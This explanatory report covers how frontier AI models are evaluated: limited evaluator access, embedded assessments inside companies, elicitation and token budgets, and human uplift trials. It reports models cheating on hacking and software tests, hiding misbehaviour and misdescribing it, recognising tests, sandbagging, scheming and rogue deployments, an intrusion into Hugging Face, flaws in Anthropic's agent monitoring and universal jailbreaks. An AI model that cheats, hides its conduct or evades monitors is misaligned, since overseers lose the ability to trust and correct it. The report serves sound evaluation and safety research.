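Charnock and colleagues found no company that had given evaluators more than 20 business days with a model. Outside evaluators had a week with Claude Sonnet 4, and AISI and Apollo Research had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. Little seems to have changed by 2026, when SecureBio had four business days with Astra.

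In a week, an evaluator can run existing tests and try ordinary prompts. With three weeks or less, they usually cannot design new tests, adapt old ones to the model, build a suitable scaffold or repeat runs that failed. They may then report that a model cannot do something when their own software caused the failure.

Even 20 days would not be enough to build a test like Zero Energy, which took AISI five months. Evaluators need to have their main tests ready before they get access to the model and use the extra weeks to adapt them, investigate odd results and repeat the important runs.

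Longer tests can delay a release and take up more of the developer's staff time. The developer may also keep changing the model, so customers receive a different version from the one the evaluators tested. The UK AI Security Institute describes how spreading tests over a model's life could reduce both problems. Evaluators would test when a model in training beats the previous best on general benchmarks, when the developer adds a tool or offers fine-tuning, and when someone outside the company publishes software that makes the model more capable. A single deadline before release would then matter less.

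### Why the finished model is not enough

Some problems leave clearer evidence during training than in the finished model. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes a configuration error at Anthropic that, in 8% of training episodes, made rewards depend partly on what the model wrote in its private reasoning. A model trained this way might learn to write harmless-looking reasoning whatever it went on to do. An evaluator who later read that reasoning could trust it too much, and would find the reason for doubt only in the training records.

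Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) is about scheming, in which a model pursues its own goals while hiding them from its developers. It argues that a finished model could escape detection if it schemed only when it was unlikely to be caught and nobody could follow its reasoning. Earlier versions of the same model might be clumsier, or their reasoning easier to follow, so an evaluator who tested them could catch what the final version hides.

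Apollo Research proposes three kinds of assessment. In the simplest, evaluators test versions of the model saved during training, or send the developer tests to run on them. They could also inspect the training data, practice tasks and rewards to find out whether the developer rewarded bad behaviour in real training.

The third kind examines the developer's decisions. Suppose staff notice alarming reasoning and add training examples with more pleasant reasoning. Doing this once may be sensible, but if they do it every time, they may train the model to sound safe. An evaluator could spot this in a log of what staff saw and how they responded.

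This case is partly speculative. Apollo Research acknowledges that nobody has yet seen a scheming model of this kind in practice, so it is unclear how to test for one even with perfect access. Nobody knows how much corrective training is too much. Apollo Research also intends to carry out these assessments itself. But Anthropic's reward error is a good reason to look at training records, even for people who doubt that scheming will ever occur. Evaluators can also test saved versions of the model while training continues, without delaying the release.

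Internal use is the other gap in testing. Developers use their most capable models for their own coding and research, sometimes before release, and a model intended only for internal use may never get a pre-release test. The damage it could do depends on which systems it can reach and whether anyone monitors it. The OpenAI models that broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026 were in internal testing at the time.

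METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) therefore assessed companies instead of model releases. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, and non-public information about how they used and monitored AI. METR concluded that internal agents could plausibly start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not make it highly robust against the companies' countermeasures. METR had to rely on what the companies told it for much of its evidence about those countermeasures, although a METR researcher had tested some of Anthropic's directly.

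### Three weeks inside Anthropic

METR (2026) reported in March that its staff member David Rein had spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor and secure its internal agents. Anthropic gave him substantial access to systems and information, and its staff answered his questions. He found several previously unknown vulnerabilities, some of which Anthropic has since fixed. None severely undermined the main claims in the company's sabotage risk report for Claude Opus 4.6.

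METR called one of the flaws "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure, according to Charnock and colleagues. Anthropic fixed another in less than 24 hours. Both were in the systems around the model, like the flaws that outsiders later found at OpenAI, so even full white-box access to the model would probably not have revealed them.

The pilot was small. One person examined some of the systems, and METR's account does not mention a test of whether staff respond properly when the monitor raises an alarm.

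### Designing an embedded assessment

The pilot was a one-off, and companies have since promised more. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has committed to giving an outside team ongoing access, with desks and company laptops. OpenAI signed agreements with its first four organisations in November. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* sets out seven choices that a developer and an evaluator must make.

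| Choice | Options | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| What to examine | Monitoring of internal agents; limits on what agents can reach; model alignment | At least these three |
| How to gather information | Systems, staff, documents | All three, with the same access as internal staff doing similar work |
| How long to stay | Fixed period; until the work meets agreed criteria; continuously | Continuously |
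| When to assess | When the developer chooses; on a schedule; after certain events; unannounced | Continuous presence, with targeted investigations after serious incidents or changes |
| Terms | Access, security, independence, legal protection | Agree all four in advance |
| What to publish | Nothing; a notice; a summary; a detailed report | A detailed report at least every quarter |
| Where to take serious concerns | No set route; a senior safety employee; the board; government | Safety employee first, then the board, with a route to government as the practice matures |

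Access to systems, staff and documents is most useful in combination. An evaluator might read in a company's records that someone reviews every alarm, then learn from an engineer that a filter discards some alarms first. The evaluator could then stage a harmless incident to see whether the alarm reaches a person.

One argument for a continuous presence is that the findings of a three-week visit soon go out of date. A fixed visit also ends on schedule even if the evaluator has just found something odd. American regulators already station at least two resident inspectors at each nuclear power plant.

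But evaluators who share an office with a company's staff for years may become reluctant to criticise them. Charnock and colleagues suggest that the evaluators' co-workers based elsewhere should periodically review the findings. The more immediate difficulty is finding enough people. Where a permanent team isn't possible, Charnock and colleagues accept regular visits of flexible length, with extra visits after an incident or a major change.

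Unannounced visits, which food and nuclear inspectors use, would show ordinary practice most accurately. They are hard to arrange at an AI company because it may need to vet visitors, prepare devices and find supervisors. A permanent team of auditors would see ordinary practice without such visits.

### Protecting secrets on both sides

Deeper access does not always weaken security. Remote evaluators often need login details that work over the internet, and anyone who steals them may gain the same access to the model. When evaluators work on site, the developer can provide its own computers in a locked room and record what they do. Courts handle a similar problem in patent cases by having experts read a company's source code on secured machines without taking copies away.

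These measures protect some secrets better than others. Apollo Research distinguishes information that is valuable only in bulk, such as training data, from information that fits in a few sentences, such as an idea for a better algorithm. A developer can protect bulk information by keeping the work on its own machines and limiting how much data leaves them, but this doesn't stop an evaluator from remembering a short idea. The developer could start with an old training run, or share only the data used between two saved versions whose behaviour differs sharply.

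To limit the remaining risk, developers have to rely on vetting, confidentiality agreements and restrictions on the evaluator's next job. Some senior American bank examiners must wait a year before accepting paid work from a bank they supervised. An evaluator who similarly had to wait before working for a competitor could pose less risk than an ordinary employee who is free to join one immediately.

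Evaluators also need to keep some test questions private, as *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) points out. A developer that saw the questions could train its next model on them, deliberately or by accident, and a high score would then mean little. Working on site makes it harder to keep the questions private, because the evaluator runs the tests on the developer's computers.

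Secure computing environments could protect both the developer and the evaluator. In a secure enclave, protected hardware runs the evaluator's test on the developer's model and releases only the agreed result. Tlaie and Farrell (2025) discuss technical safeguards of this kind for remote evaluations that require more than black-box access. But in January, Charnock and colleagues judged that such tools still had to become more efficient for large computations and easier to operate. An enclave also works better for a test whose questions the evaluator has fixed in advance than for an open-ended investigation like Rein's.

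Companies also worry about what evaluators will find. After a data breach at Capital One, a court ordered the bank to hand over a security consultant's report on it, and a court could also order the disclosure of an evaluator's notes. A developer that invites scrutiny may thus take on legal risks that a more secretive competitor avoids. Agreements can require the evaluator to warn the company of such a demand and seek confidential treatment. But Charnock and colleagues accept that developers will have to bear much of this risk, because an assessment that could never embarrass the company would have little value.

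The staff time needed is easier to reduce. Much of the preparation resembles what a company does for a new employee, and with standard contracts, each pair of organisations would not have to negotiate from scratch. Visits can still take longer than planned. For example, METR and Redwood Research's Hugging Face investigation at OpenAI took six days on site instead of two. The burden is probably heavier for the evaluators, because a small organisation that sends a researcher to one company for months has one fewer person to test other companies' models.

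## Getting the model to show what it can do

Even with good access, an evaluator has to get the model to do its best, which is called elicitation. This includes writing clear prompts, giving the model suitable tools, letting it run for longer and training it further. A model that fails a task may lack the ability, or the evaluator may have given it a confusing instruction, a broken tool or too little time. A measured score is therefore a lower bound on what the model can do.

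This holds only if the successes are genuine. A model that finds the answers to a test can score well without the skill the test is meant to measure, so evaluators have to watch for scores that are too high as well as too low.

### Prompts, software and extra training

Evaluators usually run a model inside a scaffold, which is software that gives it tools, memory and repeated attempts. A weak scaffold can end a long task early, for example when the model reaches the limit on how much text it can take in at once. McFadyen and colleagues dealt with this by replacing older text with the model's own summary of it. They also let the model submit up to 999 answers per attempt.

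Repeated submission raised success rates on all five tests in the main experiment. The gain was 6 percentage points on FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems, and 17 on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions from many fields.

Part of this gain came from the scoring, which counted an attempt as successful if any of its answers was right. Feedback also contributed. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submission added 25 points when the model received feedback on whether each answer was correct, but only 9 when it didn't. A hacker gets this feedback because a break-in either works or fails, but someone asking a medical question doesn't, and may be unable to tell which of several answers to trust. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or last answer in the runs without feedback, success rates fell on most of the tests. An evaluator who gives the model more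 help than a real user could may therefore overstate what that user could do with it.

Fine-tuning can also affect the safeguards of a model whose weights anyone can download. In October 2026, AISI reported that developers of open protein models had effectively safeguarded them by filtering some data out of the training material, but that fine-tuning might undo this protection. An evaluator who tested only the published version of such a model could miss capabilities that a determined user could give it through fine-tuning.

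### How much computing the model may use

Evaluators also have to decide when to stop a run, and they often set the limit in tokens, the fragments of words that a model reads and writes. AISI's July 2026 briefing *More compute, more capability* argues that low limits can make models look weaker than they are. Models solved about 8% of the tasks in AISI's main set of hacking exercises only when they could use at least 10 million tokens, and some tasks took up to 50 million.

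Low token limits affect long tasks most. In hacking and software engineering, AISI found that the number of tokens a model needs rises roughly in step with the time a skilled person would need. A one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, an hour-long task millions and a week-long task billions. A limit of a few million therefore gives the model a full attempt at short tasks but cuts it off during long ones. No model completed The Last Ones, AISI's 20-hour network attack, with a limit below 30 million tokens.

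AISI also calculated how the token limit affects a model's time horizon. This is the length of task the model can complete at a chosen success rate, measured by how long the task would take a human expert. For the best models, the 80% horizon on hacking tasks was about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. An evaluator who used only the smaller budget would therefore miss that the models can complete tasks about seven times as long.

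The token budget also affects forecasts, because newer models gain more from extra computing. For models released over the previous year, AISI's trend was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. An increase of that size would shorten a five-month doubling time to about three months.

Small budgets are still useful because, as McFadyen and colleagues point out, they show what people with few resources could do, while large budgets show what a well-funded group could do. But evaluators can't assume that this gap will last, because the cost per token is falling.

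Extra computing also helps much more on some tests than on others. McFadyen and colleagues ran six models from OpenAI and Anthropic with computing budgets well above the usual.

| Test | Usual budget in tokens | Largest budget tested | Average gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (tasks on a computer's command line) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
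| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The FrontierMath figure is uncertain because it comes from only 12 problems and the gains varied widely between models. The gains on the two software tests are smaller than the roughly 25% that AISI's briefing reports for the same tests because the starting points differ. The briefing measures the improvement from 1 million tokens to 10 million, whereas the table starts from the top of the usual range, where models already have most of the computing they can use. On HealthBench, extra computing made almost no difference at any point.

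### Sixty-eight unsolved problems

Mathematics is a clear example of how a budget affects a score, because a computer can check a formal proof with near certainty. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes a test of 68 open problems posed or popularised by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website cataloguing Erdős's problems, chose ones he considered important and difficult. A model must prove or disprove each statement in Lean, a programming language for proofs. It gets one attempt per problem, with up to $300 of computing and 72 hours to work.

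Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress, ran five models. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of the 68 problems, for $218 and $247. The other four solved none.

Epoch AI then gave Astra further attempts, with larger budgets and different software. Across all attempts, Astra solved 5 of the 68 problems at least once, at a total cost of more than $220,000. That was three more problems than it solved in the benchmark run, which cost roughly $20,000.

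The cheapest solution to each of the three problems cost a modest $363 to $617, and most of the money went on failed attempts. Luck mattered too, because Astra solved two of these problems in only one of three attempts.

*FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom's paper on the test, shows how easily a budget can go wrong. OpenAI had not yet published Astra's prices, so the software charged it at the rates for GPT-5.6 Sol, which were about half as high. Attempts that should have stopped at $300 ran to about $550. Astra solved a third problem for $405, which Adamczewski and Bloom left out of the score because it was over budget. This correction isn't perfect, because Astra had paced its work using a display that overstated the money left.

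Astra never solved 63 of the problems, and Epoch AI had it attempt 56 of those two to five times each, for a total of 172 attempts. A few failures don't show that Astra can't solve a particular problem, since a model that solves a problem one time in three has a 30% chance of failing three times in a row. The failures are stronger evidence when taken together. If Astra had a one-in-three chance of solving each of ten of the 56 problems, and tried each three times, it would have about a 1 in 200,000 chance of failing every attempt. So Astra could probably solve few of the remaining problems under these conditions, although different conditions might produce a different result.

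One of those conditions was that the proof had to be written in Lean. An OpenAI model had earlier resolved another Erdős problem with an 18-page proof, and the Lean version took 1.2 million lines. Astra could have found correct arguments for some problems but run out of money while translating them into Lean.

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems by 29 October 2026. Many of the solutions were among the more than 700 proofs that OpenAI released that month. Astra may not have been able to solve these problems, but the solutions showed within two months that its 3% score was not the limit of what AI could do with the list.

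### Models that recognise a test

Elicitation can also fail because of how the model responds to being tested. Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. The model may mention this in its reasoning or answer, or the only signs may be in its internal activity.

Awareness can increase during training. In an experimental training run at OpenAI, the measured rate reportedly rose from 2% to 20.6%. A low rate in an early version of a model is therefore weak evidence that the finished model's rate will also be low.

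Anthropic has checked whether its more recent models act differently when they suspect they are being tested. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity reviews the record of each test conversation, and a judge scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the model seems to have treated the situation as a test and let this affect a specific choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more in 43% of conversations. The figures for three earlier models were between 32% and 36%.

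Readers cannot tell from this percentage whether awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much, and cheema criticises Anthropic for giving little or no estimate of either. If a model recognised every test but behaved as it would elsewhere, the results would still be reliable. If it recognised only one test in twenty, but that was the test for sabotage, the evaluator could miss the danger.

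A more direct method is to change what the model believes and see whether its behaviour changes, as researchers did by editing o3's reasoning. An evaluator who cannot edit a model's reasoning can tell the model that it is in a test.

*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, November 2026) tested two Anthropic models in a situation that offered an obvious way to cheat. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7% with one added line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The older Fable 5.1's rate barely changed, from 57% to 53%.

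The experiment took only a couple of days, and peralice calls the findings very tentative. The added line may also have worked partly as a hint to behave well. Still, Fable 5.2 had cheated very little on most of peralice's other traps but did cheat on an ordinary programming task with a flawed scoring system. An evaluator who used only obvious traps could have mistaken the model's skill at spotting them for honesty.

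Awareness of being tested does not always make a model look safer. Astra, for example, sometimes used it to justify the attacks that AISI was testing for. An evaluator therefore cannot correct for this awareness by assuming that a model will behave a little worse in real use than in tests.

More realistic tests should make it harder for models to recognise that they are being tested. Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* reports that Anthropic has built scenarios from records of real internal work and run them on realistic computer systems. Anthropic still thinks its models may recognise tests more often than its researchers can detect.

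### Deliberate underperformance

A model might also deliberately underperform, which researchers call sandbagging. This is harder to spot than an ordinary refusal because the model appears to try and fail. Anthropic's 2026 risk report, as Business Standard describes it, says that a person could instruct a model to do this on tests of dangerous abilities, or the model could choose to. Its aim might be to improve its chances of release or to reduce monitoring.

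Evaluators can look for inconsistent results, such as a model that fails easy tasks but passes harder ones requiring the same skill. They can also fine-tune the model on a few examples. If its score rises by more than training on those examples could plausibly explain, the model probably had the ability already. Researchers with access to the model's internal activity can look there for signs of deliberate failure.

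None of these signs is conclusive. Ordinary models perform unevenly, and AISI found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the test. An evaluator who treated every odd failure as sandbagging would raise many false alarms.

Researchers also need known cases of sandbagging to test whether a detection method works. In December 2025, AISI published an assessment of ten methods using an auditing game, in which one team prepares models with hidden behaviour and another tries to identify them. A method that works on planted sandbagging may still miss sandbagging that arises on its own.

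### What written reasoning still reveals

A model's written reasoning can help explain why it failed, but evaluators have several reasons to trust it less than they used to.

In July 2026, AISI looked for cheating in its hacking tests, where each task had clear rules and an intended solution. All five models cheated, in between 7.8% and 14.1% of runs, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. For example, they searched the internet for solutions or attacked systems outside the test. When AISI asked them afterwards, the models described what they had done as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning was not a reliable guide to whether they had cheated either. An automated monitor counted the cases and may have missed some, so the true rates could be higher.

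Models can also do more work without writing anything down. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* found that, without a written chain of thought, Astra could probably complete about half of tasks that would take a person 15 to 40 minutes. The researchers had earlier predicted that models would pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. The new estimate is rough, because Astra scored at least 98% on 10 of their 37 tests and they had to add imaginary longer tests to fit a curve. But a model that can do this much without writing could recognise a test, or decide to fail it, and leave no trace in its written reasoning.

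The chain of thought also becomes less reliable if training rewards or penalises it, which Anthropic has done by mistake. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it therefore welcomed OpenAI's policy of not training against the chain of thought.

Sol cheated and hid misbehaviour in fairly obvious ways. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had detected this and shared the incidents, reasoning that if OpenAI could catch these faults, it would probably also catch more dangerous ones. METR said it could become more worried if future models showed far fewer faults, because those models might have learned to hide them.

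The argument is reasonable, but it makes test results hard to use. Fewer visible faults could mean that a model is safer or that it is better at hiding them, and METR says that traditional testing before release cannot determine which. The model's internal activity may give more clues, but outsiders rarely have access to it.

### One model, three time horizons

Cheating can affect a model's score, as METR's attempt to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's ability shows. METR gives a model software tasks of different lengths and estimates its 50% time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. METR counted an attempt as cheating if the model exploited a flaw in the test or used a forbidden strategy. In one case, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same software.

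The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR treated those attempts.

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual rule) | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave it out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not reported |

An example with invented numbers shows why the results differ so much. Suppose a model tries ten tasks that would each take a person 16 hours. It solves three properly, cheats on four and fails three. If cheating counts as failure, the model succeeds 30% of the time, so its 50% horizon is shorter than 16 hours. If cheating counts as success, it succeeds 70% of the time, so its horizon is longer than 16 hours. If the four cheating attempts are excluded, it succeeds on three of six tasks, so its horizon is about 16 hours, but this estimate is based on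 only six attempts.

The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* reports that only 5 of the 228 tasks in METR's test would take a person 16 hours or more. A few results can therefore change the estimate a lot, and any figure far above 16 hours is mostly extrapolation. When METR excluded the cheating attempts, it had no data for several of the most informative long tasks. The resulting interval extends to 11,400 hours, which is more than five years of full-time work.

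The choice of rule changes what a reader would conclude about the model. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* notes that a horizon of 11.3 hours would put Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February. A horizon of 270 hours, nearly seven working weeks, would be an enormous advance in a few months.

METR's usual rule, which counts cheating as failure, is the most sensible of the three for measuring software skills because it gives credit only for work the model did properly. But it may underestimate a model that cheats on tasks it could have solved honestly. Counting cheating as success gives credit for the wrong skill, and leaving out those attempts biases the sample if the model cheats more often on harder tasks. It is better to fix the flaw in the test and run the task again, although evaluators often lack the time to do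 this before a release. The instructions also need attention, because METR thinks their exact wording can affect how often a model cheats.

METR did not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. It still concluded, based on the long-term trend and other test scores OpenAI had shared, that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models at software and research and could not fully automate AI research. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) similarly reports that Sol did not reach the company's "High" threshold for AI self-improvement. But the two judgements are not fully independent, because METR had to use some of OpenAI's results after its main measurement failed.

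METR's estimates were already uncertain before Sol. Its estimate for Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) explains that METR needs tasks that a model fails as well as tasks it can do, and that Opus 4.6 had solved some of the hardest ones available. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that abilities relevant to AI research were still becoming harder to measure.

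### What an evaluator should report

Readers can judge a score only if they know how hard the evaluator tried to raise it. A useful report describes the version of the model, the prompts and tools, any fine-tuning, the number of attempts and the feedback the model received. It also explains how the evaluator counted cheating and gives the results under other reasonable ways of counting it, as METR did for Sol. If the evaluator found signs of test awareness, the report should state how often they appeared and whether the model behaved differently when they did.

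Auditors should report the computing budget alongside the score. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), for example, estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5, given 2.5 million tokens per task, would succeed 80% of the time at hacking tasks that take an expert 16 minutes, provided they resemble the tasks in AISI's test. Readers can see from this what AISI measured and how far the result might apply.

The evaluator should also say whether scores were still rising when testing stopped. McFadyen and colleagues measure this by comparing the score at the full budget with the score at half the budget, then converting the difference into a gain per tenfold increase in computing:

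gain per tenfold increase = (score at full budget − score at half budget) ÷ log₁₀(2)

If a model scores 40% with 5 million tokens and 43% with 10 million, its score is still climbing quickly, at about 10 points per tenfold increase in tokens. McFadyen and colleagues treat anything below 1 point per tenfold increase as weak growth, which corresponds to a gain of less than 0.3 points over the last doubling. In a test with 500 runs, two successes during that doubling would exceed this threshold, so evaluators should publish the whole curve as well as a verdict on whether it is flat.

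By this measure, all ten models tested on AISI's set of hacking exercises were still improving at 50 million tokens. On The Last Ones, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a newer version of Claude Mythos Preview both levelled off before the 100-million-token limit. Sonnet 4.5 seems to have been unable to get any further, while Mythos Preview had already completed most of the steps. A flat curve also applies only to the evaluator's scaffold, and better tools could make it rise again.

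Repeated runs provide another check. Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* describes running GPT-5 on the mathematics test 32 times to see whether it kept solving new problems. Epoch AI concluded that another 100 attempts would not uncover many more solutions.

Testing with large budgets is expensive, so AISI is trying to predict the results from runs with smaller budgets and to define a minimum budget for an informative test. Until evaluators have such methods, they should report a score that was still rising at the largest budget tested as a minimum. A developer could use such a score to show that a model had crossed a danger threshold, but not that it was safely below one.

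## Judging how far a model would help someone do harm

A model can score well on a biology test and still be of little use to someone trying to grow a virus. That person has to ask the right questions, notice wrong answers and do delicate work by hand, and the released model may refuse to help. Evaluators judging misuse therefore need four separate estimates.

| Quantity | Evidence needed | Who outside the company can gather it |
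|---|---|---|
| What the model knows | Answers to questions that experts have written and checked | Anyone with access to the model, although refusals lower the score unless the developer supplies a helpful-only version |
| What the model can do | Whole jobs, such as writing a laboratory protocol or attacking a simulated network | Specialist evaluators and government institutes, with a laboratory to check biological results |
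| How much it improves a person's performance (uplift) | A trial that randomly assigns people to work with or without the model | Research groups with participants, ethics approval, laboratory space and several months |
| How much of that help survives safeguards | Attempts to defeat the released version's safeguards, or a trial with the safeguards on | Government institutes and invited testers, since companies may ban ordinary customers who try |

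A model that does well on one of these often does poorly on another. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) gave AI agents the records behind 20 real laboratory decisions and asked them to choose the next experiment. The best agent, GPT-6 Astra, met only 41% of the grading criteria. The agents interpreted earlier experiments well, and one-sentence hints showed that they had the knowledge to choose better, but they did not apply it unprompted.

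People can also get less out of a model than it is capable of. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices up to 13 hours to solve biology problems on a computer. Those with AI were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet, but the models often did better alone than when novices used them. A multiple like "four times" should be reported with the underlying scores. The commentary *Novice Uplift?* points out that these were roughly 5% without AI and 17% with it, so the assisted novices still got most answers wrong.

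### What a question set can measure

Question sets are the cheapest method. In October 2026, Scale AI published DualChem, developed with CAISSI, the American government's testing centre. Experts compiled 600 chemistry questions with both harmless and harmful uses, and Scale tested about 30 models on them. Models typically got about 50% right and the best got about 67%, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*.

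With 600 questions, a score of 67% has a margin of error of about 4 percentage points either way, so DualChem can rank models fairly precisely. It is less clear what 67% means, because a score that looks mediocre could be well above an expert's. On AISI's own chemistry and biology questions, people with PhDs or similar experience scored between 38% and 48%. Scale's research lead said the company also wanted to study how much a model could help a novice. A test that only models take cannot measure that, because it does not compare people with and without the model.

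In DualChem, models often identified a question's harmful use and answered anyway, and their willingness to answer did not depend on how they rated its risks and benefits. More refusals would not necessarily be better, since chemists have good reasons to ask most of these questions. But a model whose answers don't depend on its own risk ratings is poorly equipped to refuse the right ones.

Scale keeps the questions private, but even a private set becomes less useful as models improve. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026) used a statistical method to estimate how well each question separates stronger models from weaker ones, and found that many no longer did. Recent gains were concentrated in the harder questions, which researchers think are more relevant to real risks.

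Frontier models now rarely score low enough on question sets to reassure evaluators. METR (2026) notes that in early 2025 OpenAI's o3 had already outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. When a model scores high, evaluators need a more expensive test. A developer's own *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) cautions that higher accuracy on a multiple-choice chemistry test does not by itself demonstrate an operational ability to make chemical weapons.

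### The novice laboratory trial

The more expensive test is a human trial. In one of AISI's studies, non-experts wrote instructions for recovering a virus from its genetic material. The odds of producing a feasible protocol were 4.7 times as high for those with AI as for those with only the internet. Odds differ from probability, so if 20% of the internet group had succeeded, 54% of the AI group would have. Someone would still have to carry out the protocol to recover the virus.

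*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether novices could do the laboratory work. Active Site, a research nonprofit, recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. It randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and frontier models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to use the internet alone. Both groups worked for eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory in Massachusetts. They received goals but no protocols, and had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones.

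Three of the five tasks formed a core sequence modelled on the steps for building a virus from its genetic code: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing virus particles. Participants used a harmless virus, and the staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them. The models ran without safety classifiers, so the trial came close to measuring uplift without safeguards.

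Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core sequence (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). In a survey, specialists and experienced forecasters had predicted success rates of 27% with AI and 12% without.

Other measurements tended to favor the AI group. In cell culture, 69% succeeded with AI and 55% without, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. When Hong and colleagues split the later tasks into 22 steps, the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. Combining all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. That estimate is more sensitive than the main result, but they chose the analysis after seeing how few people had finished.

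Participants' opinions also suggest a modest benefit. Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. Over the eight weeks, people with AI came to think it helped them less, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

### What the trial could have missed

A trial's statistical power is its chance of detecting an effect of a given size if the effect is real. Researchers usually aim for at least 80%. Hong and colleagues planned for 90%, which required about 75 people per group, assuming that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would finish. The trial had nearly that many people, but the tasks were much harder than they had expected.

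With so few successes, only a very large difference could be statistically significant. Given five successes in the internet group, at least 13 of the 77 people with AI would have had to succeed, more than two and a half times the internet group's rate.

Hong and colleagues calculated the power to detect a doubling and a tripling of the odds. Recalculating with the strict test they used for the main result (a one-sided Fisher's exact test) gives lower figures.

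| True success rate with AI, if 6.6% succeed without it | Power as published | Approximate power with the exact test |
|---|---|---|
| 12% | 36% | 25% |
| 17% | 73% | 60% |
| 22% | Not reported | 80% |

AI would have had to more than triple the success rate, from 6.6% to roughly 22%, for the trial to have the usual 80% chance of detecting the effect. Active Site would have needed at least 250 people in each group to detect a doubling with the same reliability.

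Once a trial's results are in, its confidence interval is a better guide than its power to which effects remain possible. For the core sequence, the interval runs from about a quarter of the internet group's success rate to 2.6 times that rate. The trial is therefore decent evidence against a fivefold effect from mid-2025 models, but a doubling remains possible. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* explains that when only about 6% of participants succeed, one or two lucky ones could swing the result.

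A doubling could matter a great deal. If 1,000 novices attempted the sequence, about 66 more would finish. That doesn't establish how much the danger would grow, because an attacker needs more than laboratory skill. Forecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* thought that if a repeat of the trial found a fivefold uplift, a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely. Nobody has outbreak data to check this judgement against.

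### Testing what the safeguards stop

The trial could not show how much help an ordinary customer would get, because the classifiers were off. To find out, AISI's testers pose as attackers and look for universal jailbreaks, techniques that get a model to answer many kinds of prohibited requests. In its trends report on models released up to October 2025, AISI reported finding one for every system it tested. The answers it extracted were nearly as accurate as those from a similar model with no safeguards.

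The effort needed to bypass safeguards varied widely between models. An expert needed 10 minutes to find and apply an already public weakness in one model. A model released six months later took an expert more than seven hours and required a new attack. Both tests concerned biological misuse, one of the best-defended areas. AISI often found it much easier to get models to answer other kinds of harmful request, and basic, widely available jailbreaks still worked on some recent systems.

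More capable models did not reliably have stronger safeguards. In a public competition that AISI helped run, capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in how well models resisted attacks. AISI attributes the differences mainly to how much work companies put into their defences. People who download an open-weight model (whose files the developer has published) can cheaply remove its refusals, and the developer cannot repair their copies.

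Expert hours are an imperfect measure of protection. AISI expects that a novice would need far longer than seven hours to develop a similar attack, but once an expert shares a working one, a novice can copy it in minutes until the company blocks it. It would help if evaluators also reported how quickly the company detected and fixed each weakness.

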